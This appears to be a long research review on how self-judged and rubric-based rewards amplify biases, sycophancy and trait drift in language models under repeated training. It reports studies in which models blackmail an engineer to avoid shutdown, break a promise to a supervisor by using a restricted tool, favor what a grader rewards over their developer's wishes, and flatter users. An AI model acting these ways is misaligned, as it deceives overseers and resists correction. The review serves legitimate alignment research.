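Moonshot warns that its rubrics may favor answers that seem confident and assertive, even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, and that Kimi K2 may therefore overstate its certainty at times. One reason it gives is that the rubrics reward direct, decisive answers. Under the core rubric on clarity, for example, an answer should offer "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice.

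The other reason is harder to reconcile with the published rubrics. Moonshot writes that the prescriptive rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging, such as "I might be wrong", but neither of the two rules it lists does so. One covers compliments, and the other covers sentences about why the answer is good. The list may be incomplete, in which case outsiders can't check the real standard. Or the critic may have applied the second rule to any comment that an answer makes about itself, in which case the critic's standard differs from the written one.

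"It depends on your savings, and I don't know what they are" is a sensible reply to the nurse who is thinking of becoming a teacher, but under these rubrics it could lose to "Stay in nursing." Calibration might not fix this and could make it worse. If Kimi K2 hedges more often when its mathematics is wrong, training against the verifiers would teach the critic to treat hedging as a sign of a bad answer. That rule may be fair in mathematics, but it is a poor one for career advice. Moonshot mentions the rubrics' preference for confident answers only as a possible side effect and doesn't measure it.

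### What developers disclosed in 2026

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, adopted a similar approach in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* presents two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to Fireworks AI's *What DeepSeek V4 Says About Training Platforms*, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained judges the answers itself, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, adds that this reduces the need for large-scale human annotation but still requires rubric-guided data.

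These are secondhand accounts from companies that sell services to model developers, so they are better evidence of the general design than of how well it works. When training rewards a model for its judgments, the most important detail is what determines whether a judgment counts as correct. In Kimi K2, verifiers determine this for at least some tasks. If rubrics determine it in DeepSeek's models, whoever writes the rubrics strongly influences what the judge learns.

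Anthropic now uses a far longer text than the 2022 principles. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss a constitution of about 20,000 words that Anthropic uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says the text directly shapes the behavior of its model Claude, but warns that Claude's outputs might not always follow it. A text this long can explain the reasons for a rule and describe exceptions, but it also gives a judge more considerations to weigh against one another.

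### Whether reasons carry over

Anthropic has published experiments on whether teaching a model such a text changes what it does in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of model-written examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma:

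| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Claude resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first set of examples, Claude did the right thing every time, but training on them had little effect. Kutasov and colleagues got a better set by adding instructions that encouraged Claude to think about its values, then removing those instructions before training. In the second set, Claude also explained why it did the right thing.

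In the advice examples, a person asks for help with an ethical problem and Claude only has to give advice. This is quite different from the test, where Claude itself can send the blackmail email. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice also did better than those trained on dilemmas similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

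The advice examples are themselves open-ended tasks without a verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote them. It drafted each request from a section of the constitution, improved the request, answered it, and rewrote the answer using that section. This process is close to the critique and revision of 2022, except that the model now works from a text with much more explanation. Without the final rewriting step, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting therefore mattered, but it is unclear whether it helped by giving better reasons or by making the answers better in other ways.

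Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through reinforcement learning in a smaller model. However, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so a model can evidently learn what the constitution contains without fully applying it to itself.

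However, training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered misbehavior in the test but not in the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Their work is good evidence that taught principles can carry over to new situations, but a low score on one test does not show that they have. The tests also concern serious misconduct, so they offer little evidence about whether principles help a model judge a letter or a story.

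### The same words, read differently

A written standard has advantages over a judge's unstated taste. Its wording stays the same from round to round, people can debate it, and developers can correct its faults, as Bai and colleagues did when their assistant became too harsh. But a judge must still read and apply the standard to produce a reward.

In Constitutional AI, the model that compared the answers did not train along with the assistant, so it applied each principle the same way throughout. Kimi K2's critic keeps changing during training, so it can come to apply the same rubric differently. Early on, it might treat two sentences about the father's years as a ferry pilot as part of a suitably empathetic letter, but after thousands of updates on mathematics and code, it might treat them as unnecessary detail. The verifiers would not detect this change, because they check only whether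 the critic can recognize correct answers.

What a model learns from new training also depends on what it learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. Two critics with the same rubric could plausibly also reach different judgments because of their earlier training.

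A judge can also be unreliable in some situations. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's existing reward model to select examples of good behavior in the dilemmas, the results were even worse than with a simple check that Claude had resisted temptation. They think the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations. They also say their methods do not solve the problem of making rewards consistent with the constitution.

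A developer could at least detect some changes in how a critic applies its rubrics by having people judge a fixed set of answer pairs under each rubric, then having every new version of the critic judge the same pairs. If the critic started to reject letters that people had found suitably empathetic, it would no longer be applying the rubric as they did. This check would work best for rules such as the ban on opening compliments, where people rarely disagree. For the nurse's decision, the developer would first have to decide whose judgment to use.

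## How a judge's bias grows under training

Testing a judge on a fixed set of pairs that people have judged can show that it is biased, but not how much the bias will affect the model it trains. If a judge slightly prefers religious condolence letters, the model might barely change, or it might end up writing no other kind. The outcome depends on the training as well as on the size of the bias.

### A vote that stopped tracking the truth

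In mathematics, researchers can measure the reward and the accuracy separately. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own majority vote and used the correct answers only for testing. The model answered each question 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1. R-Zero uses a similar vote, but people wrote the questions for Shafayat and Tajwar's model, so a Proposer couldn't have caused any failure.

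The model trained separately on three sets of problems. Each time, its accuracy on new competition problems peaked at about double the starting level. On two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, 17,398 harder problems called DAPO, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the model's reward and its distance from the reference model both jumped suddenly. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every question with incoherent text and the answer 1.

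A model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority vote, so it gets the highest possible reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, training will push the probability of the right answer toward 0. The collapse on DAPO went further, because the model learned a single answer, "1", that earned the reward on every question, even though it can't have been the most likely answer to most of them at the start.

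Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training early. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, was enough to find the right moment.
- They took the labels from the untrained model and never updated them. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy, so updating the labels had added risk without much benefit.
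- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. The model showed no collapse in three passes through the data, and its accuracy was close to that of a model trained with correct answers on all of DAPO.

The third remedy may only delay the problem. On the easy problems, the reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little signal for the model to learn either right or wrong behavior from. The remedy also conflicts with how self-play usually works. R-Zero, for example, favors questions that split the vote.

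*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar decline in the vote's accuracy in three Qwen models. It also describes a method that kept the accuracy stable by adding rephrased versions of each question. But there is still no general rule for when such training is safe, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) described the question as unsettled.

### What judges favor

A condolence letter has no correct score to compare a judge's score with. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one feature at a time, making them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compared the judges' choices with people's on 100 pairs of answers per feature, with three people judging each pair. The judges were four reward models and three general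 models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the list 89.5% of the time. On average, they disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. But a strong preference isn't necessarily a bias. People liked the lists about as much as the reward models did, and disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The general models chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

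Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' biases in a sample of 2,500 preference pairs from the training data. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. These are mild tendencies, and the answers with lists may often have had better content. In the controlled pairs, where the content was similar, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Some of the amplification therefore happens while the reward model is learning from the data, before it is used to train another model.

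Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that writes better answers is right to prefer them. A fair test has to compare a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers that people consider equally good. POP's model graded its own answers more leniently than GPT-4o-mini did, but it might have graded other models' answers just as leniently.

In most self-play loops, one model writes all the answers to a task, so a bonus that the judge gives to all of them cancels out. The harmful form of self-preference is the judge favoring the model's most typical answers over its less usual ones.

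### Judging research ideas

Those tests cover faults that someone had already thought to look for. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested overall judgment on a task with no verifier, which was to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them.

The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time at first. Discussing the proposals in pairs and keeping only strongly held judgments raised agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs.

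The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so almost every model's score could have come from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, we can't tell from these scores which model judges best. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers and the models both had too little to work with. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The models used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

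Claude Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those 74 are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on same-prompt pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the prompt. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but this result matters more for self-play than the overall score, because a judge in a self-play loop nearly always compares several answers to the same prompt.

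### How a small preference compounds

Suppose a judge scores religious condolence letters 0.1 points higher than equally good letters that aren't religious. With reward *r* and penalty weight β, the ideal result of training makes each letter's probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(*r*/β). To find the new odds, meaning the share of religious letters divided by the share of the others, add up the probabilities of the religious letters, add up those of the others, and divide the first total by the second. If the two kinds have the same range of scores apart from the gap, everything else cancels:

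$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of religious letters under the reference model, *p′* is the share after training, and Δ is the gap in reward. If *p* is 20%, the odds of a religious letter are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With Δ and β both 0.1, training multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.72, which raises them to 0.68 and the share to about 40%.

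If the judge and the reference model stay fixed, further training doesn't raise the share beyond 40%, because that is already the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty. But a system can also make each round's finished model the reference for the next round. The odds then grow by the same factor every time:

| Round | Share with a fixed reference | Share with the reference reset each round |
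|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 83% |
| 4 | 40% | 93% |

After *k* rounds with resets, the odds have grown by a factor of exp(*k*Δ/β), the same as in a single round with a penalty *k* times weaker. If Δ = β, even a trait found in only 1% of answers would reach 60% after five rounds.

Language Self-Play keeps its reference model frozen, as in the middle column. Kimi K2's penalty is closer to the one in the right column, because it measures each update from the previous version of the model.

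A changing judge can raise the share just as much, even with a fixed reference. If the gap doubles to 0.2, the share rises to 65%, as it does after one reset. Judges can change that quickly, as the meta-judge in the Meta-Rewarding experiments did after one round of training.

The penalty can also be too weak to matter. Shafayat and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001, while an answer that matched the vote earned one point more than an answer that didn't. With those values, the formula multiplies the odds of the matching answer by exp(1,000), so the reference model placed no practical limit on the collapse. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal result, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

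The same reasoning applies to self-preference. As a simple model of it, suppose the judge adds *s* times the log-probability of an answer under the reference model to that answer's score. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the ideal result is

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+s/\beta}.$$

When *s* equals β, training squares each probability and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model writes one letter 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the first letter's share rises to 69% after one round. If the reference is reset after each round, the share reaches 84% after two rounds and 96% after three. The more common letter gradually replaces the other even though neither was better, much as the most common answer does in a vote.

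### When agreeing with the user earns more

Answers that share a trait don't all get the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Let *g* be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. With β as the weight of the penalty, the change in the trait's share is

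$$p' - p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive when answers with the trait tend to have higher values of exp(*r*/β). For the religious letters, the covariance is about 0.275 and the average in the denominator is about 1.344, so their share rises by 0.205, from 20% to about 40%. If the model never shows the trait, the covariance is zero, so optimizing a reward can't create a trait in this way, though it can strengthen one the model already shows.

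Because of the exponential, a few high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 0.5, while nine in ten answers that agree with the user score 0 and one in ten scores 4, for a lower average of 0.4. Training with a penalty weight of 10 makes agreement very slightly rarer, but a weight of 1 nearly quadruples the odds of agreement. A test with gentle training could therefore show agreement falling when stronger training would make it rise.

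Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The gap predicted the direction of the effect. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and more truthful on the rest, which were the majority.

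Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to people's comparisons and see this as a reason to replace human feedback with written rules or a model's oversight. But there is reason to doubt that a model would do better, because the general models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' results chose flattering answers far more often than people did.

The covariance formula holds for any fixed reward, whatever its source, so it should also apply when a model scores its own answers. This is an inference, because Shapira and colleagues tested separate reward models, not self-judging loops. When the judge changes during training, each round has a new reward, so the formula applies to one round at a time.

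### A bias can grow under an unbiased judge

The covariance can be positive even if the judge gives the trait no weight, as long as the model's better answers happen to have it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained this correlation into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a request contained the words "can you", about half the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the other half were poor and usually didn't.

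GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in 41% of the preference pairs it produced, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. People who labelled such pairs showed much the same pattern. A preference label records which answer won but not why, so a reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the word itself. In new pairs with similar content, it scored answers that mentioned AI 0.61 points higher on average.

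With a penalty weight of 0.1, a gap of 0.61 would multiply the odds by about 450. In the experiment, training raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%, whether it used reinforcement learning or DPO. Four outside reward models all scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar. They still picked more answers with it as they chose from larger samples, because those answers were better. The share didn't rise when Hahm and colleagues removed the difference in quality, but when they left a small difference, choosing the best of 16 answers raised it from 11.0% to 33.2%.

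Nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and a wish to avoid being shut down, all became more common in the same test. A reward model trained on the same preference pairs also raised the share of answers that mentioned AI in models without the flaw, from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a strong link between quality and bias ever arises naturally. Weaker links seem likely, since a model learns to write well from texts that also have particular styles and opinions. If a model's warmest condolence letters tend to be its religious ones, training it with a judge that scores only warmth will make it more religious. Human judges would have the same effect, but in self-play every answer comes from the model in training, so the link can persist through every round.

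### Learning what the grader wants

So far, the model has only become more likely to write what scored well. It might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

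They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards one way of writing code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. If the two copies then write code differently, each leaning toward the style its documents said the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over its developer. Averaged over 14 coding tests, this tendency grew during the run, though not equally in every test. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, the copies' behavior changed much less over the run.

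The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of the model | Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% |

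The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could make it look like an improvement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post about the same experiments, reports a similar result in a test that pressures the model to falsify regulatory reports.

The o3 run was not self-play, so the strength of the effect with a self-judged reward is unknown. The effect would still matter there because it could spread a judge's bias to situations where the bias has never affected a score. For example, a model that has only learned to write religious letters might give the nurse ordinary career advice, while one that has learned that its judge likes religion might bring religion into that advice.

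### What the remedies cost

Each remedy limits useful learning along with the bias. A fixed reference stops the share of religious letters at 40%, but if the judge gives warm letters the same advantage of 0.1, their odds are also multiplied only once. Fixed labels kept the mathematics runs stable, but in J-Zero a frozen Judge stopped helping after a few rounds. Shafayat and colleagues needed only about 170 correct answers for early stopping. For letters, people would have to judge samples from every round, because a benchmark graded by a model can fail to show that a collapse is coming, as happened with G-Zero.

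A developer who knows about a bias can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops a trait from becoming more common. For the religious letters, it is the gap of 0.1. Of all the ways to keep the share from rising, this one changes the trained model least, but it needs a reliable detector for the trait. Length is easy to detect, which is why SCOPE's length penalty could work. Agreement with a mistaken user can be subtle, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The deduction also doesn't make the trait less common than it was before training. If the untrained model told 80% of nurses to stay in nursing, the model trained on the corrected reward would still tell 80% to stay.

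Another option is to retrain the judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, added the fault to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a standard test of reward models. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the training widened that gap. This method takes fairly little work, but someone has to identify each fault first.

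Neither approach would do much about a trait that comes with better answers. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. With one, the share of answers that mentioned AI still reached 100%, and the trained model beat the original in more than 90% of comparisons. The other two held the share to 59% and 67%, but the trained models won only 64% and 70% of comparisons. Collecting new preference pairs and retraining the reward model had a similar drawback. By the fifth round, this had largely suppressed the bias, but the answers were also improving more slowly. Nearly all of the model's good answers mentioned AI, so the pairs included few good answers that didn't. To make letters warmer without making them more religious, someone would have to supply warm letters that aren't religious.

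## Whether repeated self-training shifts a model's traits and values

A biased judge can make a trait more common, but a model might also change simply because it keeps training on its own outputs. Researchers have made three claims about this effect, each of which needs its own measurement: that the outputs lose variety, that an existing trait grows stronger, and that the model's values change.

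Suppose a model writes 100 condolence letters before several rounds of training and 100 afterwards. Comparing the letters within each set measures variety, while counting the religious ones measures a trait. A trait can become more common without reducing variety. If the number of religious letters rises from 20 to 40, the set is more evenly split between religious and non-religious letters than before. Researchers can learn little about the model's values from either measurement. To study values, they have to use the same tests before and after training to check what the model endorses on contested questions, what it refuses, and whether it tells the truth when lying would benefit it.

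### What iterated learning predicts

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of the one before. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies how this changes a language. The learners start with a prior, meaning how likely they think each possible language is before they hear any sentences, and update it using the previous learner's sentences. If each learner then picks a language at random, in proportion to the updated probabilities, the probability of picking each language eventually converges to its prior probability, whatever the first speaker said.

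A small example shows why. Suppose there are two kinds of writer: devout ones, who make 80% of their letters religious, and secular ones, who make 20% religious. Every learner starts out giving a 30% chance to the devout habit. It reads one letter by its predecessor, updates, picks a habit, and writes a letter for the next learner. After a religious letter, the probability of the devout habit is

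$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63,$$

and after a letter that isn't religious it is about 0.10. A devout writer's successor is therefore devout about 52% of the time (0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.10), and a secular writer's about 20% of the time.

| Generation | Chance of a devout writer if the first was devout | Chance of a devout writer if the first was secular |
|---|---|---|
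| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 52% | 20% |
| 2 | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 32% | 29% |
| 4 | 31% | 30% |

Both chains end at the prior of 30%. Giving each learner more data slows the convergence but doesn't change the endpoint. If each learner read five letters, the chance in the first chain would still be 86% after one generation. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that a slight, steady increase in the length of the training sessions can keep the original language from being lost.

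The result assumes that all learners share one prior, learn only from their predecessor, and pick a habit in proportion to its probability. If they always picked the likelier habit, this chain would settle at 50%. The result also assumes that no one selects which letters get passed on. If a judge were twice as likely to pass on a religious letter as any other, and the learners didn't allow for this, the chain would settle at about 39%. A judge can therefore move the endpoint away from the prior even when the learners don't change.

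People seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. In an experiment described in *Iterated Learning* (2007), each participant in a chain learned a mathematical function from the previous participant's answers, and the chains converged to the learners' biases. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that these chains reached a rising straight line within four generations, whatever function they started with.

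Guo and colleagues also describe a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily strengthens the biases in a language model's prior, if learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than its prompt, so the proof doesn't directly cover it.

Under this result, a trait will keep growing only if it is in the prior. In the example, the devout habit fell from 100% to 30% because the first writer was more devout than the learners expected. If every round of training restarts from the same original model, we would expect traits the original lacked to fade and its existing traits to return.

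### Planted traits mostly stayed flat or faded

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) They first fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models to show one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstition about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or a tendency to give risky financial advice (which they call misalignment). They then trained each successive model on the previous model's outputs.

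GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100 on 12 fixed questions. A trait counted as growing if it scored at least 15 points above its planted level in the fourth round or later.

| Training method | Each round starts from | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the last model's answers | The original model | Mostly flat or fading |
| Imitating documents the last model wrote | The original model | Growth in 12 of 270 runs |
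| DPO, preferring the last model's answers to the original's | The last model | Growth across a wide range of settings |
| The same DPO | The original model | Mostly flat |

With enough data, imitation could preserve bliss for at least 20 rounds without strengthening it. Growth was erratic. The belief in luck grew with 24 examples to plant it and 30 or 40 new answers per round, but it had almost vanished by the sixth round when 26 examples were used to plant it.

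Roe and colleagues also repeated the imitation runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. When they kept the same planted model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. This rate varied widely between traits. Hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 runs, but luck did not grow again in any of its 20. When they planted the trait afresh, it grew in only 1 of 170 runs. This may understate how often traits grow, because replanting often failed with so few examples and left no trait to grow.

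When a trait did grow through imitation, the model's answers usually became incoherent. One model that had learned to express a belief in luck ended up writing little but good-luck emojis. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural defense, since an incoherent model is easy to notice. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because in the runs where it grew, the models stayed fluent while praising people for plans such as stopping their medication.

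### Why preference training was different

In the DPO experiments, the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one usually came from the original, with no judge comparing their quality. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the luck and bliss traits grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. The answers stayed fairly coherent, but their sentences became much shorter.

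These runs also show that a trait can grow without the answers becoming less varied. The average number of plausible next words rose as the belief in luck grew. It dropped only in the runs where the answers became incoherent.

A model trained by imitation usually copies its target imperfectly, while DPO pushes the model past the target, away from the original model's answers. If the next round starts from the newly trained model and also uses it as the reference model, these shifts add up, as they do in the formula for a biased judge. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this. In the one restarted setup where a trait grew, it stopped growing after the second round. Continuing from the last model wasn't enough by itself to make a trait grow, since a trait planted through documents didn't grow when Roe and colleagues trained one model continuously on its own documents.

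The self-rewarding systems also use DPO and start each round from the last round's model. Temporal Self-Rewarding is especially close to the risky setup because it takes many of its rejected answers from the initial model. A judge does choose its pairs, but Hahm and colleagues found that even an unbiased judge can strengthen a trait that correlates with better answers.

Roe and colleagues used small datasets, single-turn requests and only 12 questions per trait, so their results are weak evidence of how often traits grow in commercial training. The results do show that the starting point of each round, which a developer can change fairly easily, affects trait growth.

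### Regular verbs and lost constructions

Guo and colleagues studied the generated language itself. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations, restarting from the same base model and using 50,000 passages each time. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

The share of regular verb forms in English rose from 62% to 87%, and German and Turkish also became more regular. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten generations.

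Sentence structures became less varied. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted about nine. A model could therefore still write a grammatical condolence letter but have fewer ways to show tact.

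A third measure rose and then fell. It tracks how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, and selection made a large difference to it:

| What entered the next generation's training | Consistency at the start | After ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| All the passages | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| The best 70%, according to a larger model | 0.41 | 0.48 |

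The larger model scored passages by whether a reader could answer questions about them, whether they contradicted themselves, and whether they kept their meaning when summarized. Discarding passages at random didn't help, so the benefit came from which passages the filter kept. Even with the filter, the share of regular verbs rose to 71%.

Guo and colleagues also started one chain from artificially regular text. Its consistency began higher, at 0.52, but ended at 0.33, close to the 0.31 of the ordinary chain. This matches the theory's prediction that different starting points lead to the same end. The experiments did not measure values.

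### A gender gap that grew

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured a social bias instead. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then on biographies it wrote itself. To test the model, they gave it human-written biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician.

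Their main measure compares how often the model correctly identifies the profession of men and women who do the same job. If it identifies 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses as nurses, the gap for nurses is 20 points. They combine the gaps for all professions by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The combined gap was 10.3 before any training on biographies and 13.2 after the first round of training on human text.

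| Later training data | Combined gap at the end, restarting each round | Combined gap at the end, continuing from the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | Not tested | 12.6 |
| Human openings of 30 tokens, completed by the model | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| Biographies written by the model after seeing three human examples | 18.9 | 13.5 |

The human-only run is the best evidence that the model's own text caused the gap to grow, because further training on human text slightly narrowed it. Mixing human and synthetic text didn't stop the gap from growing in the second row, where roughly half of each biography was human-written.

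The pattern is less consistent than Proskurina and colleagues say. In the bottom-right run, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to its starting value. In the restarted run with human openings, the gap for nurses went from 8 points in the third round to 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. Other tests of bias also gave conflicting results. When the model continued training on completed openings, one measure of gender bias doubled, but the share of cases in which it preferred a stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

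They also argue that bias grows before ordinary measures reveal a problem. In the first round on completed openings, the gap rose by more than two points while general knowledge scores barely moved. Those scores later fell a lot, but they also fell in the human-only run, so much of the decline probably came from repeatedly training a small model on biographies.

### Why the experiments disagree

Roe and colleagues found that restarting from the original model mostly prevented traits from growing, whereas Proskurina and colleagues found growth whether or not they restarted. The most obvious difference between the studies is where the trait came from. Roe and colleagues planted traits that their original models showed weakly or not at all, so each restart tended to remove them. Proskurina and colleagues measured a bias that their model had already learned from human text, which restarting couldn't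 remove.

Iterated learning explains this difference, but not the full size of the gap. The gap reached 17.9 or more in both restarted runs, whereas we would expect it to move back toward 10.3 if the chain were only returning to the pretrained model's habits. The model may write more stereotyped biographies than the ones it learned from, perhaps because unusual cases disappear first, and this loss of variety would make a bias grow.

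Roe and colleagues also used larger models and far less data per round, and they ignored any growth of less than 15 points. The tests differ too, since one detects an opinion about luck in the text of an answer and the other measures the gender gap through a choice between two professions. Tracking a planted trait and an existing bias in the same runs would help separate these explanations.

### Which training stages move values

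Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly tested how training shifts a model's position on contested questions, although they used fixed data instead of a self-training loop. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, defined by party, education or religion, disagreed. They then trained three base models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from entirely one group's to entirely the other's.

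Their agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, out of those that match either group. Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic majority's answer, and the trained model gives that answer on 85 of every 100 such questions. The score is 0.85, so training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

Every sequence of training stages amplified the imbalance on rephrased training questions. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

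| Training stages, in order | Amplification | Attempts to undo an existing preference in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Strong | Roughly balanced data works |
| Imitation, DPO | Strong | A strong preference takes a clear majority of opposing answers |
| Imitation, GRPO | Weaker | No mixture works for some models |
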